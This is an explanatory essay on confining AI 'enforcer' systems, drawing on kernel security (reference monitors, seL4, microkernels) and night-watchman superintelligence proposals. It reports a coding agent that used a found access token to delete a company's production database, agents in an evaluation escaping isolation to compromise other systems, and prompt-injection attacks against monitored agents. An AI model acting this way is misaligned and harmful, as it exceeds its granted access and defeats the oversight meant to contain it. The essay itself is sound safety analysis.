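# Minimal-scope designs for AI systems that enforce rules among other agents

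## The question and the security ideas behind it

Minimal-scope enforcement is a design idea from AI safety. An AI system, called the enforcer, receives authority over other agents, human or artificial, and may use it only to make them keep certain rules about how they treat one another. These interaction rules cover what one agent may do to another or to another's resources, but not how an agent lives or what it wants. They could ban theft, for example, but could not require anyone to save for retirement. In the most ambitious proposals, for a "night-watchman AI", the enforcer is far more powerful than anyone it polices but only keeps the peace. More modest versions would police the AI agents on one company's network or in one online market.

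People who disagree about nearly everything can still agree to ban robbery, and a system that only prevents robbery may have fewer ways to go badly wrong than one that tries to make the world good. But an enforcer needs enough power to stop the strongest agent under it, and that power can usually be used for other things. Can anyone build an AI that has power over other agents and confine it to enforcing rules about how they interact, and would the confinement last?

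Computer engineers have worked on a smaller version of this problem since at least the early 1970s. A shared computer has one program with power over all the others, and much of security engineering consists of keeping that program small, checking it, and limiting the damage when something goes wrong.

### A market with five rules

Picture an online market with a buyer agent, two seller agents, a courier agent and an enforcer. The buyer orders from a seller and pays the enforcer, which holds the money. The courier carries the goods and records the delivery. The market has five rules:

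1. No agent spends another's money.
2. The enforcer releases payment only after the courier has recorded delivery.
3. Every paid order eventually ends in a delivery or a refund.
4. Sellers do not secretly coordinate prices.
5. Nobody deceives anybody.

All five are interaction rules, but they differ greatly in how hard they are to enforce, even though they look similar on paper. For Rule 1, the enforcer compares the owner of an account with the sender of a request, which takes perhaps a page of code. For Rule 5, it would need to know what was true, what the seller believed, and what the buyer came away believing.

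A 1988 essay, *Markets and Computation*, proposed markets of this kind, in which programs pay one another for computing resources. The underlying system would keep each program's information, access and resources separate unless the program passed them on. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) describes the modern form, a "sandbox economy" of linked digital markets where AI agents trade with one another. The main argument for making the enforcer a machine is that such agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so people will often be unable to supervise them in real time and the guardrails have to be in place beforehand.

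### Why programs need a referee

Programs on a computer share a processor and memory. If nothing kept them apart, a bug in one program could overwrite another's data, a hostile program could read everyone's passwords, and a program stuck in a loop could freeze the machine. The operating system prevents this. In *seL4*, Heiser (2026) defines the kernel as the part of the operating system that executes in the hardware's privileged mode. Everything else runs with fewer rights and depends on the kernel for protection.

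*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes a way to confine a program to its own memory with two pieces of hardware. The first is a register that holds the starting address and length of the program's memory. The hardware checks every memory reference against these two numbers. If the memory starts at address 4,000 and runs for 1,000 places, the hardware allows a reference to address 4,200 and blocks one to 5,300. The check would be worthless if any program could change the register, so the second piece of hardware is a single bit, the privileged state bit, which must be on for a running program to change it.

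One program, the supervisor (in modern terms, the core of the kernel), runs with the bit on. An ordinary program can turn the bit on only through an instruction that, in the same step, transfers control to the supervisor at a planned entry point. It can therefore request a privileged operation but cannot perform one. The supervisor also protects itself with the same wall it maintains for other programs.

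None of this depends on what a program is for or whether its author meant well. In the market, the accounts correspond to the memory. A seller agent can ask the enforcer to make a transfer but cannot edit a balance.

### The reference monitor and the trusted computing base

The general form of this idea comes from a study for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, even though some of them might be hostile and able to write their own programs. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported that commercial systems were hopeless for this because their designers had guarded against accidents but had not seriously considered deliberate attack. Teams hired to break into such systems had succeeded every time. Anderson noted that a failed break-in would have shown only that one team had not found a hole.

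Anderson's panel recommended a reference monitor, a component that checks every reference a program makes to data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The list can take the form of a table, with a row for each party that acts, a column for each thing acted on, and permissions in the cells. In the market's table, the column for the buyer's account has "spend" in the buyer's row and nothing in the sellers' rows.

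A reference monitor must meet three requirements. It must be tamper-proof. It must always be invoked, because any program that can skip the check becomes part of the security machinery and must itself be tamper-proof and open to full analysis. And it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody knows whether it works in every case, and there is no basis for certifying the system.

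Anderson applied these requirements to GCOS III, a Honeywell operating system of the time. The hardware checked memory references, but programs needed the supervisor for input and output, and most of the supervisor ran with the checking suspended, so the monitor was not always invoked. Treating the supervisor as the monitor could answer that objection, but the monitor would then have 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many for anyone to analyse completely. Successful break-ins had already shown that the system was not tamperproof. The designer of an AI enforcer could similarly count a large language model as part of the monitor. The monitor would then check more, but nobody could fully analyse it.

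The trusted computing base, or TCB, is everything whose failure could break the security guarantee. "Trusted" here means that people have to rely on something, whether or not it is trustworthy. The TCB usually includes more than the monitor. For AI agents, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by security researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, includes the host operating system, the mechanisms that isolate the agent, the written policy, and the reference monitor that applies it. The AI model stays outside the TCB, and the rest of the system treats it as an operating system treats a hostile program.

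What the TCB contains depends on the rule. Suppose the courier throws a parcel in the river but records it as delivered. The enforcer releases the payment, as its code requires, and the buyer has paid for a parcel that never arrived. So for Rule 2, the TCB must include either the courier's record or whatever checks that record. For Rule 1, the courier doesn't matter. The TCB also includes the policy, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that enforcing a policy does not show that it captures what people intended.

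Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles for protection mechanisms, two of which are most relevant here. Economy of mechanism means keeping the design as simple and small as possible. This matters because someone has to inspect the mechanism line by line to find mistakes that open unwanted paths. Such mistakes never show up in normal use, because normal users don't try those paths. Least privilege means that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges that will do the job. This limits the damage from an error and leaves fewer suspects when someone misuses a privilege. A less famous principle, least common mechanism, is awkward for any enforcer, because a mechanism that all users depend on has to satisfy every one of them, which is presumably harder than satisfying a few. Saltzer and Schroeder offered the principles as warnings, not absolute rules.

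*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) applies least privilege to AI agents. An agent's permissions should match its current task and expand only with explicit authorisation, rather than being granted broadly at deployment. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) argues that this is not enough. An agent with no access to sensitive data may still have authority to approve someone else's access, and permissions that look harmless individually can be dangerous in combination when agents act in sequence or influence each other. The point about approval also applies to enforcers. If the market's enforcer cannot spend money but must consent to every transfer, it has very few permissions and can still veto any trade.

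### Three meanings of "minimal"

"Minimal" can mean three things. The enforcer can have a narrow aim, pursuing nothing except keeping the rules. It can have narrow authority, so that it could not do much else even if it tried. Or it can have a small mechanism, simple enough for people to check. Proposals tend to switch between these meanings, but an enforcer can have one of these properties without the others.

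An accident in April 2026 shows that an agent can have a narrow aim without having narrow authority. A coding agent working for PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car-rental businesses, deleted the company's production database. Nobody had asked it to delete anything; it was trying to fix an unrelated problem. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives the account of Railway, which hosted the database. The agent found an access token on the user's machine and used it to send the deletion request. Railway offers tokens limited to one workspace or one project, but this one gave access to everything in the account. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported a 30-hour outage. Railway later recovered the data, and its deletion requests now take 48 hours to become final. The agent's task was small, but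 the token's access determined how much damage the agent could do.

The seL4 microkernel is a small mechanism with broad authority. (A microkernel is a kernel cut down to the functions that nothing outside it can provide.) It has about 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, compared with tens of millions in a mainstream operating system, and its developers have a machine-checked proof that the code does what its specification requires. It is about as easy to check as a kernel can be. But it runs in the hardware's privileged mode, and all isolation between programs on the machine depends on it. Its small size makes a flaw less likely but doesn't reduce the damage a flaw could do.

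The same machine can also contain the reverse combination, a large mechanism with narrow authority. LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4, can reuse a Linux device driver by running it inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with strict limits on what it can reach. Heiser reports that one Linux network driver has 4,775 lines of code, while the native LionsOS driver for the same device has 569. A reused driver also relies on a lot of other Linux code. Heiser would not use one for a safety-critical device, but the driver cannot compromise the rest of the system, whatever goes wrong inside the virtual machine.

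A language model can occupy a similar position. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *KAIROS*, built a monitor around a coding agent. The monitor applies a written policy to most of the agent's actions and uses a language model to rule on the cases the policy leaves open. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks that hide instructions in the material an agent reads, the share of successful attacks fell from 47.0% to 2.7%. Because the model reads untrusted text, an attacker might manipulate it, so the design prevents it from overruling the policy's refusals or letting an action bypass the monitor. The model can still wrongly allow an action that the policy leaves to it, since narrow authority limits the effects of its mistakes but does not make them less likely.

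### Where the analogy with kernels is open to doubt

"Always invoked" is a realistic requirement for a kernel because a program can act only when the processor runs its instructions. If the kernel stops giving the program processor time, the program stops acting.

Agents can act outside the system that the enforcer monitors. Two sellers could fix their prices over another network, or their owners could do it in person, and the enforcer would see only two ordinary price lists. A courier could steal a parcel in the street, and human traders do not run on any machine. *Virtual Agent Economies* treats this kind of leakage as permanent: a market of AI agents may never be fully sealed off from the human economy, "at least, not if it is to have value".

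Hempel and colleagues state that their guarantee assumes the monitored channels are the only ones leading outside. It excludes covert channels and any harm an agent does purely through the text of its answers. These are fair assumptions for a coding agent in a sealed virtual machine, but in the market the exclusions leave a good part of Rule 4 and most of Rule 5 outside the guarantee. Sealing can also fail. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites an incident in which agents under internal evaluation, with some safeguards reduced, got around their isolation through shared infrastructure, and they compromised systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face.

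Another difficulty is interpreting the actions that do pass through an enforcer. A kernel receives requests with a clear meaning, such as a request to open a file. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent may instead work through bare clicks and keystrokes. Rules about clicks break as soon as the page changes, and rules about intentions may not correspond to anything the enforcer can observe. Permissions are also harder to set for an agent. An ordinary app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can write its permissions once, but the permissions an agent needs change with its instructions. An agent told to comment on one item in a software project's issue list needs write access to one comment box, and if it is then told to summarise the item, it needs different permissions.

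Anderson, Saltzer and Schroeder all expected a monitor to provide only part of a system's security. Anderson assumed that other measures would identify the users, guard the building and protect the communication lines. Saltzer and Schroeder viewed the user and the line to the terminal "with suspicion" because neither was under the system's physical control, and they accepted that contracts or barbed wire fences would do part of the job.

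The analogy therefore seems to hold for some rules and fail for others, depending on where the protected thing exists. If the market's money consists of entries in the enforcer's own ledger, it can't be spent anywhere else, and Rule 1 works much as memory protection does. But a price-fixing agreement can exist anywhere. To pursue it, the enforcer could read the sellers' private messages, then monitor the other networks they use, then watch their owners. Each step brings the enforcer closer to being "always invoked", but also gives it authority over something outside its original scope.

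## Proposals for an AI that only keeps the peace

The most ambitious designs take their limits from political philosophy. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick defended a minimal or "night-watchman" state, which protects people from force, theft and fraud, enforces their contracts, and provides nothing else, such as schools or pensions. Even this state must protect its own position as the enforcer, because it could not protect anyone if private groups could use force as they pleased.

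Four proposals from the past 25 years would give an AI a similar job, on scales from one planet to every inhabited galaxy.

### From the Sysop to the space probe

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, described the Sysop, a superintelligent AI that would act as an operating system for all the matter in the Solar System. People could do anything they liked with the matter they owned, but trying to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house, for example, would return an "illegal operation" error, much as a program gets an error when it references memory outside its own range. Yudkowsky called the scenario "incredibly anthropomorphic" and used it only to show that a very powerful AI need not be meddlesome.

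The argument for a Sysop starts from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most people live as software in independent communities called polises. Suppose each polis ran on its own superintelligence and chose its own rules. If attack is easier than defence, an aggressor will eventually appear and conquer everyone who lacks a strong protector. Yudkowsky compared this to turning over cards until the ace of spades appears. If defence is easier, the polises are safe from conquest, but outsiders can't rescue the inhabitants of a "hell polis", where the rulers create and torture trillions of victims. A Sysop, a single system underneath all the communities, would prevent both the conquest and the torture.

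The Sysop would also hand out property. Yudkowsky suggested giving each of the six billion people then alive an equal share of the Solar System. Anyone who created a new citizen would have to give that citizen a minimum living space, so that people could not become poor by copying themselves. Someone whose share held 100 such spaces could create at most 99 new citizens.

Yudkowsky imagined an AI with the very broad aim of acting well towards humanity. It would not be programmed to be the Sysop, and would take on that role only if it predicted good results. Its restraint would come from its own judgement, so nothing in the design would hold it to the role if that judgement changed.

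In August 2022, David Dalrymple, a researcher who publishes online as davidad, proposed a "night-watchman singleton" whose goal would itself be limited. A singleton, in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's usage, is a single decision-maker at the top of the world order with no rival. Dalrymple's version would guarantee its citizens, human or AI, a baseline of security and nothing more. Everyone could then have their own AI, because the watchman would keep those AIs from going to war. Dalrymple accepted that a single failure of the watchman could be fatal for everyone.

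Neyman (2025) independently arrived at nearly the same idea in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. Neyman imagines that the United States and China are racing towards superintelligence and expect it within a year or two, and that researchers have more or less worked out how to train AIs that people can trust. The two countries could then build a night watchman together as the centrepiece of a treaty that ends the race.

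Neyman's watchman works mostly at the level of countries. If it saw Russia preparing to invade Poland, it would tell Russia that the invasion could not succeed, and if Russia went ahead anyway, it would destroy the weapons without injuring people. National police would still handle individual murders. Neyman hoped that every major power could accept a watchman this limited, and that it would leave the large questions about the future to a wiser and safer humanity. Getting China to agree might require an exception for Taiwan, which Neyman thought sad but perhaps necessary.

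In *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), the research organisation Forethought extends the idea to space. It argues that punishing aggressors cannot work between galaxies. If an aggressor conquers a galaxy, those in neighbouring galaxies may not find out for millions of years, and may then prefer to strengthen their own defences rather than retaliate. So every probe leaving the Solar System would carry a nightwatchman powerful enough to overrule everyone in the colony that the probe founds, and no probe could leave the colony without a copy. These nightwatchmen would enforce a short universal code that requires respect for property and forbids destroying the universe (which may be physically possible) or creating astronomical amounts of suffering.

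Forethought "would probably oppose" the nightwatchman without strong guarantees that the system would enforce only the narrow code. Forethought would not trust any present government with such surveillance, but it expects that engineers will eventually be able to build provably secure AI systems with precisely specified remits.

### Duties beyond the interaction rules

All four proposals include duties that go beyond rules about how agents treat one another.

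| Proposal | Interaction rules | Duties that go further |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky: Sysop | No killing or coercion; no abuse of created minds; no use of another's share of matter | Dividing up the Solar System; setting a minimum endowment for new citizens; carrying out inhabitants' requests |
| Dalrymple: night-watchman singleton | No violation of any citizen's boundaries; no war between citizens' AIs | Guaranteeing baseline access to natural resources |
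| Neyman: night-watchman ASI | No invasion, genocide or large-scale bioterrorism | Preventing or auditing rival superintelligences; protecting and improving itself; limiting claims to space; preventing lock-in, such as AI-enforced authoritarianism; stopping extortion |
| Forethought: nightwatchman on every probe | No seizure of others' property; no destroying the universe; no astronomical suffering; enforcement of contracts whose parties ask for it | Controlling rival superintelligences; blocking probes without a watchman; anti-racing rules; perhaps collecting taxes |

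The ban on rivals is probably the hardest of these to drop. It differs from an ordinary interaction rule because building a superintelligence doesn't in itself injure anyone. But an enforcer that a rival can overpower fails Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be tamper-proof. Nozick's state stops private armies for much the same reason. Although the ban's aim is narrow, enforcing it requires wide action, since the watchman has to inspect AI training runs or whole industries. Neyman would soften the ban by having the watchman keep improving itself, so that it could safely let others become more capable.

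A ban on threats of violence would be an ordinary interaction rule, but a broader ban on extortion would require the enforcer to judge which kinds of pressure are fair. In Neyman's example, the United States tells Muslim countries to sign a deal or it will publish drawings of Muhammad. Publishing the drawings breaks no rule about force or property, so the offence lies in attaching the threat to a demand. A commenter on Neyman's post objected that most bargaining uses some kind of leverage, and that few nations would give it up.

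Neyman defends the limit on space claims with a thought experiment. Suppose that in 1700 England had signed a treaty that gave the other major powers parts of Canada and England the whole Milky Way except Earth. Nobody today would feel bound by it, because the signatories could not speak for later generations and had no idea what they were trading. The commenter who objected to the extortion rule thought this limit unnecessary too, since the world would ignore such a treaty.

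Another commenter raised a problem that is harder to dismiss. Countries negotiate today knowing that war is the last resort. If the watchman bans war, something else has to happen when talks fail, and whoever does best under that fallback has the stronger bargaining position. An enforcer that only forbids fighting therefore still influences who gets what. On Earth, the fallback could be present property rights. Space has none, so somebody has to choose a starting point, and the choice favours some parties over others.

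Forethought's proposed duty to enforce contracts, by contrast, stays close to Nozick's view. Suppose Earl on Earth promises to devote some of his resources to something Andy in Andromeda values, and Andy promises in return to run copies of Earl's mind. If Andy cheats, Earl may keep his side of the bargain for two million years before he finds out. A local nightwatchman could check on Andy, but only if both had agreed to that when they made the contract. Forethought also lists taxes, which don't depend on anyone's agreement, with a "maybe", as a way to pay for things like scientific research or defence against aliens.

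The proposals also differ in whom they protect. Yudkowsky's and Dalrymple's protect individuals. Neyman's rules mostly protect states from one another, but they also cover genocide within a single country. Including genocide seems right, but it means that the watchman's remit depends on the size of the harm as well as on who did what to whom.

### Scoring the world by its worst-off citizen

Dalrymple's is the only one of the four that comes with a mathematical objective. In symbols:

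U = minᵢ min(bᵢ, rᵢ)

Here bᵢ is the score for violations of citizen i's boundaries, and rᵢ is the score for how far citizen i falls short of baseline access to natural resources. Each score is zero when there is no violation or shortfall and negative otherwise. U is the lowest of these scores across all citizens.

One advantage of the formula is that U can never rise above zero, so the watchman gains nothing by making people richer, happier or more virtuous once they are secure. Another is that the watchman can't offset one person's murder with small gains for millions of others, as it could if the formula added up the scores.

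Dalrymple's formula can ignore serious harm when somebody's score won't improve. Suppose Ana lives in a remote settlement where nobody can restore the water supply, so her resource score is stuck at −0.5. Ben and everyone else are at zero, and U is −0.5. If someone then injures Ben and his boundary score falls from 0 to −0.4, a sum of the scores would fall from −0.5 to −0.9, but U stays at −0.5. It would stay there even if a billion people suffered the same injury. The formula can also lead the watchman to cause harm. If it could raise Ana to −0.45 by pushing everyone else down to −0.44, U would rise, so the watchman would do it.

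In a large population, somebody is nearly always in Ana's position. If each of eight billion citizens has an independent one-in-a-million chance of a grave violation on any given day, there will be about 8,000 grave violations a day, and the chance of a day without any is about e⁻⁸⁰⁰⁰, effectively zero. Unless the watchman can prevent all of them, it has no reason to act on anything less grave. Preventing all of them would presumably mean watching everybody. Neyman's design avoids this problem by leaving ordinary murders to the police.

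One repair is to break ties by comparing the next-worst score, and then the one after that. Hurting Ben would then count against the watchman, but the plan that raises Ana's score by 0.05 at everyone else's expense would still win. The repair also leaves open how to put the two kinds of score on one scale. Somebody has to decide how much missing water is as bad as a broken arm, which is the sort of value judgement Dalrymple hoped to avoid.

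All of these problems disappear if every citizen's score can reach zero, because U equals zero only when every score does. So a lot depends on whether a world without violations or shortages is attainable.

### Defining a violation without defining the good

In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), Dalrymple, writing as davidad, proposed the deontic sufficiency hypothesis ("deontic" means having to do with duties and permissions). It holds that people can find an understandable list of features of possible futures, each scored at zero or below, that meets two conditions: humanity very probably survives if all the scores are near zero, and technology within reach can very probably bring them to zero.

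Such a list would require much less than everything humans value and much more than "don't kill everyone". Dalrymple compares this to protecting someone's hearing, which you can do by keeping the sound below 80 decibels, without understanding music.

A footnote to the proposal would also help Ben. During an initial period, while the AI builds planetary-scale infrastructure, only the effects of its own actions on the scores would count. Ana's missing water would then not count, since the AI didn't cause it, while any injury the AI did to Ben would count in full. Injuries that other people did to him would not count either, even though preventing those is a watchman's main job.

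The hypothesis remains unproven. Dalrymple was optimistic about it mainly because of work by Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant on boundaries, meaning whatever separates a living thing from its surroundings, such as cell membranes, skin, garden fences and national borders. Critch treats boundaries as more basic than preferences. You can respect a bacterium by leaving its membrane intact, without knowing what it wants, if it wants anything. Similarly, Dalrymple says in a remark reproduced in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* that an AI could respect the natural boundaries of humans without valuing humans as ends in themselves.

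Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, gave a formal definition based on Markov blankets. A Markov blanket is a layer of variables between an inside and an outside. Once you know the state of the layer, learning about the outside tells you nothing more about the inside. Critch's version adds direction and time and allows the separation to be approximate. It divides the world at each moment t into four parts: the interior V, the passive boundary P that takes influences in, the active boundary A that sends them out, and the environment E. For a person these are roughly the organs and thoughts, the senses, the muscles and voice, and everything else. The leak inwards at each step, called infiltration, is

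I(Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ)

I stands for mutual information, measured in bits. The formula measures how much knowing the present environment would help you predict the person's next state if you already knew everything about their present state, including their senses. If the value is zero, everything that reached the person came through the senses.

Suppose a blade is equally likely to strike or miss its victim. If the victim doesn't know about the blade, only the environment contains information about the outcome, and infiltration is one bit. If the victim sees the blade coming but can't dodge, their senses already contain that bit, so infiltration is zero even though the wound is the same. The formula fails in the second case because it measures correlation, which doesn't distinguish being warned of a stabbing from being stabbed.

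Dalrymple's own test, described in the comments on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"* (2024), relies on causes instead. It compares two models of a person and the surrounding world. In the simple model, the world affects the person only through the usual channels, such as perception. The richer model has the same variables but lets anything affect anything. An act "pierces" the boundary if it makes the simple model's predictions worse, relative to the richer model's, than they would have been without the act. By this test, the stabbing counts whether or not the victim saw it coming, because seeing a blade can't cause a wound through ordinary perception.

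The mathematics is unfinished. Critch's definition uses a single clock for the whole world, which Dalrymple considers "clearly inadequate". In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), he says he would rather record only which events can cause which, while Garrabrant wants to define boundaries without relying on time. Moving objects are also difficult to handle. If the variables describe small regions of space, and a grasshopper may hop left or right, no fixed set of regions surrounds it in both futures.

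### Violence, cancer, propaganda and consent

Boundaries handle violence best. Stabbings and deliberately released plagues break through a person's normal exchanges with the world, so they count as violations under the definition, without any theory of what makes a life good. Less direct attacks give stranger results. In the same comments on *Agent membranes/boundaries*, someone asked Dalrymple about enclosing a house in concrete with the owner inside. He answered that this would probably count, because the normal model of a person includes walking to nearby streets. But if the owner is already effectively a prisoner, more concrete adds no prediction error and so no violation. Destroying all of a person's food would almost surely not count either. Dalrymple therefore also wants some positive goals, such as clean water and food, which the resource term rᵢ covers in his objective.

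Cancer, by contrast, develops inside the boundary, so the watchman has no duty to cure it, and treating people without being asked would itself be a violation. In Dalrymple's view, withholding a cure is "definitely not" a violation, since failing to help someone is not an act of interference. Viruses are harder for the definition to handle because a cell often lets a virus in through its own machinery, just as it lets in food. A commenter couldn't see how to tell the two apart without mentioning what the cell would prefer, and the definition is supposed to avoid preferences.

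The approach has serious trouble with propaganda, because ordinary speech reaches people through their senses without piercing any boundary. Sounds that cause damage would count as violations, as would stimuli far stronger than people normally encounter. Dalrymple was unsure about advertising. The approach would allow advertising that works as it always has, but he admitted that existing advertising is "already pretty bad". He called this a weak point of the whole concept. Rule 5, which bans deception in the market from the previous section, would have the same problem.

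One drastic remedy he suggested is to forbid autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with humans at all. Isolated AIs of human-level ability would examine every proposed action and reject any that a person could read as a meaningful message. That would prevent superhuman persuasion, but it would also keep Neyman's watchman from warning Russia before destroying the weapons. Dalrymple's alternative is a criterion for deception. It requires a model of what people believe, and he concedes that describing human minds as sets of beliefs is not fully accurate.

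An enforcer also has to account for consent. If it checked only whether someone was being cut, it would stop a surgeon from removing a patient's tumour. Critch proposes a "boundary protocol", a procedure by which people can open their own boundaries. Dalrymple thinks this is better than his own version if it works, but he doesn't yet see how to fill in the mathematics. Propaganda is a problem here too, because a system that can persuade anyone of anything can also obtain anyone's consent. Other cases seem to need a decision that can't be derived from a definition. A commenter on the dialogue asked when a fetus acquires a boundary of its own, whether euthanasia always violates one, and how much alcohol you may serve a guest.

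### Objections and replies

Several readers of Neyman's post asked why anyone who could align a superintelligence would stop at a night watchman. One argued that if AI might still cause human extinction, nobody should give it the power to settle international conflicts, and if it won't, people should aim for much more than peace. This leaves out the possibility that people could specify and verify a few prohibitions long before they could do the same for everything they value. The deontic sufficiency hypothesis is in effect a bet that they can. Another commenter doubted that a model could be trained to have a purely narrow aim. Researchers have found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can change how it acts much more widely, so a model trained to be a good watchman would probably pick up other values too.

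Some harms cross no boundary. One commenter on *Agent membranes/boundaries* imagined Bob, who wants to hurt Steve. Bob creates minds of the kind he remembers Steve would care about and torments them, without ever telling Steve. This doesn't cross Steve's boundary, though the obvious reply is that the Sysop would step in because the new minds have boundaries too. That reply doesn't answer the commenter's larger point, which is that a clever attacker will look for harms that no human thought to rule out, so fixing every loophole humans can find may not help much.

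Widening the boundary to include everything that matters to Steve doesn't solve the problem, because people would cross it constantly in ordinary life and the enforcer would have to decide which crossings Steve would have accepted. Another commenter argued this and concluded that no reasonably precise definition could be useful and also come close to guaranteeing safety. The examples don't support a conclusion that strong, but they do suggest that boundaries will work better for bodies and property than for relationships and beliefs.

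*Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* (D'Alessandro, 2024) challenges the broader hope that moral rules make an AI safe. Deontology is the family of ethical theories based on duties and prohibitions rather than on producing the best results. It appeals to safety researchers because it is popular, fairly easy to formalise and committed to avoiding harm. D'Alessandro argues that neither morality nor safety guarantees the other in an AI, and that people should choose safety when the two conflict. An AI that sincerely follows moral rules could be dangerous. Suppose it believes that causing harm is much worse than failing to provide a benefit, and that harming people requires their consent. Since every birth exposes someone to harm without their consent, the AI might conclude that people should stop having children.

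Defenders of boundaries can reply that they are writing a safety specification, not a moral theory, and would change a rule that turned out to forbid births, whatever its philosophical merits. But if they reply this way, they have to judge each rule by its results, and they can no longer cite the moral appeal of "do no harm" as evidence that a rule is safe.

A world can also go badly wrong without any violations. Suppose AI systems automate the whole economy, wait until people have forgotten how to run it, and then stop maintaining the machines. People starve, though the systems have attacked nobody. One reply is that the systems had promised to keep working, so stopping takes something from the people who relied on them. That reply works only if somebody made such a promise and it covered this case. The resource guarantee in Dalrymple's objective handles the case without a promise, because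 the shortage itself lowers U. But then the enforcer has to keep the food supply going, perhaps by taking over the farms, which is much more than keeping the peace.

Aggressors raise the opposite problem, since stopping them may require crossing their boundaries. If the enforcer may do so whenever that reduces total violations, it is weighing outcomes again and could justify injuring one innocent person to save two. Dalrymple has suggested that the watchman should defend everyone's boundaries, including aggressors'. Neyman's plan to destroy weapons but spare soldiers fits that idea if the watchman is so much stronger than everyone else that it never needs to hurt anybody.

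That superiority worries critics who object on political grounds. Nozick's tradition treats freedom mainly as non-interference, which means that nobody stops you. Republican philosophers such as Philip Pettit define it as non-domination, which means that nobody has the power to interfere with you at will. A slave whose kind master never gives an order suffers little interference but is still a slave. On this view, a night watchman could leave everyone alone and still dominate them. A commenter on Neyman's post raised a similar worry, doubting that an AI could be "in charge of the world, but also really chill".

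To meet this objection, the enforcer would have to be unable to interfere outside its rules, and the people living under it would need good reason to believe this. A narrow aim is not enough, because the kind master has one too. Forethought's condition comes close, asking for strong guarantees about what the nightwatchman would do. Even with such guarantees, a small group that could rewrite the rules would be the master. Forethought wants updates to come only from legitimate authorities, for instance through a vote, and Neyman would require a consensus of the major powers.

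## Deciding what the enforcer must contain

All four night-watchman proposals include duties beyond keeping the peace, each for a plausible reason. Kernel designers face the same problem, because almost any service would be useful to somebody if the kernel provided it. Keeping an enforcer small requires a stricter test than usefulness.

### Liedtke's test

*On µ-Kernel Construction* (Liedtke, 1995) proposes a rule for what a microkernel may contain. A function may stay in the kernel only if moving it out, and so allowing competing versions, would prevent the system from doing something it must do. Making the system faster is not a good enough reason to keep a function in the kernel.

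Speed is excluded as a reason for putting something in the enforcer, even though a slow system may be useless, because designers can easily misjudge what makes a system slow. The makers of two early microkernels, Mach and Chorus, moved services back into the kernel because passing messages between separate programs took too long. Liedtke (1996) showed in *Toward Real Microkernels* that the delay came mostly from how they had built their kernels. On the same type of processor, a short message took 115 microseconds in Mach and 5 in Liedtke's own kernel, L4.

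To apply the test, a designer first has to write down what the system must do. Liedtke assumed a computer whose programs cannot all trust one another and derived two requirements. Independence means that a programmer can build a subsystem that no other subsystem can disturb or corrupt. Integrity means that other subsystems can rely on that subsystem's guarantees, so they need a way to address it and a channel to it that no third party can alter or overhear.

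His example was a key server, a program that hands out pairs of cryptographic keys and guarantees that each pair is valid and goes to only one customer. The kernel needs nothing specific to cryptography for this. It only has to protect the server's code and data, stop anyone else from reading or changing a key, and let the customer check that the key came from the server. The server provides the guarantee, and a second key server with different terms could run beside it.

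Liedtke kept three mechanisms inside the kernel:

- Address spaces determine which memory a program can reach, so programs must not be able to edit their own.
- Threads are the activities running inside address spaces, and they communicate by passing messages. The kernel has to control which address space a thread runs in, or a thread could move itself into someone else's. It also has to carry the messages, because programs in separate address spaces have no other safe way to start cooperating.
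- Unique identifiers let the kernel deliver a message to the right place and let the receiver know who sent it.

In theory, cryptography could replace the identifiers. Liedtke rejected it because it would be far too slow for messages within one machine, and because everyone has to trust the kernel anyway. Since he considered speed, even he didn't apply his test with complete strictness. He also conceded that nobody could prove his list minimal, because there is no agreed measure of minimality.

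Decisions about who gets how much memory are made outside the kernel. The kernel offers three operations on pages, which are fixed-size blocks of memory. A program can *map* one of its pages into another program's address space, so that both can use it. It can *grant* the page, which removes it from the giver's address space. It can also *flush* the page, taking it back from every program that received it, directly or indirectly. The recipient has to agree to a mapping or a grant, but not to a flush.

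### Mechanism and policy

The test builds on the older idea of separating mechanism, the means of allowing or blocking actions, from policy, the decision about which actions to allow. In *The Nucleus of a Multiprogramming System*, Brinch Hansen (1970) described a small kernel for the RC 4000 computer on which whole operating systems ran as ordinary programs. Most operating systems of the time assumed a single way of working, such as running jobs in batches, and users who needed another often found them hopeless to modify. On the RC 4000, users could switch between operating systems or run several at once. The programs formed a family tree in which each parent could give its children part of its own resources and start, stop or remove them.

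Brinch Hansen's claim that this kernel had "no built-in strategy" was almost true. But the kernel did have a scheduling policy, which gave every active program a turn on the processor whatever its place in the tree, and what amounted to an inheritance rule, which returned a child's resources to its parent when the parent removed it.

The designers of Hydra, a kernel built at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1970s, acknowledged that it still contained some policy. In *HYDRA/C.mmp*, Wulf, Levin and Harbison (1981) called its separation of policy from mechanism a compromise. They wanted ordinary programs to set all the policies, but such a program might be buggy or malicious, or take more than its share of the machine. Some decisions must also be made too quickly for the kernel to consult an outside program each time. The kernel therefore chose which program to run next by a fixed scheme based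 on priorities and time limits, while outside programs called policy modules set those values. In *Policy/Mechanism Separation in Hydra*, Levin and colleagues (1975) argued that the policy remaining in the kernel served only to settle conflicting requests for physical resources, and only as far as fairness required.

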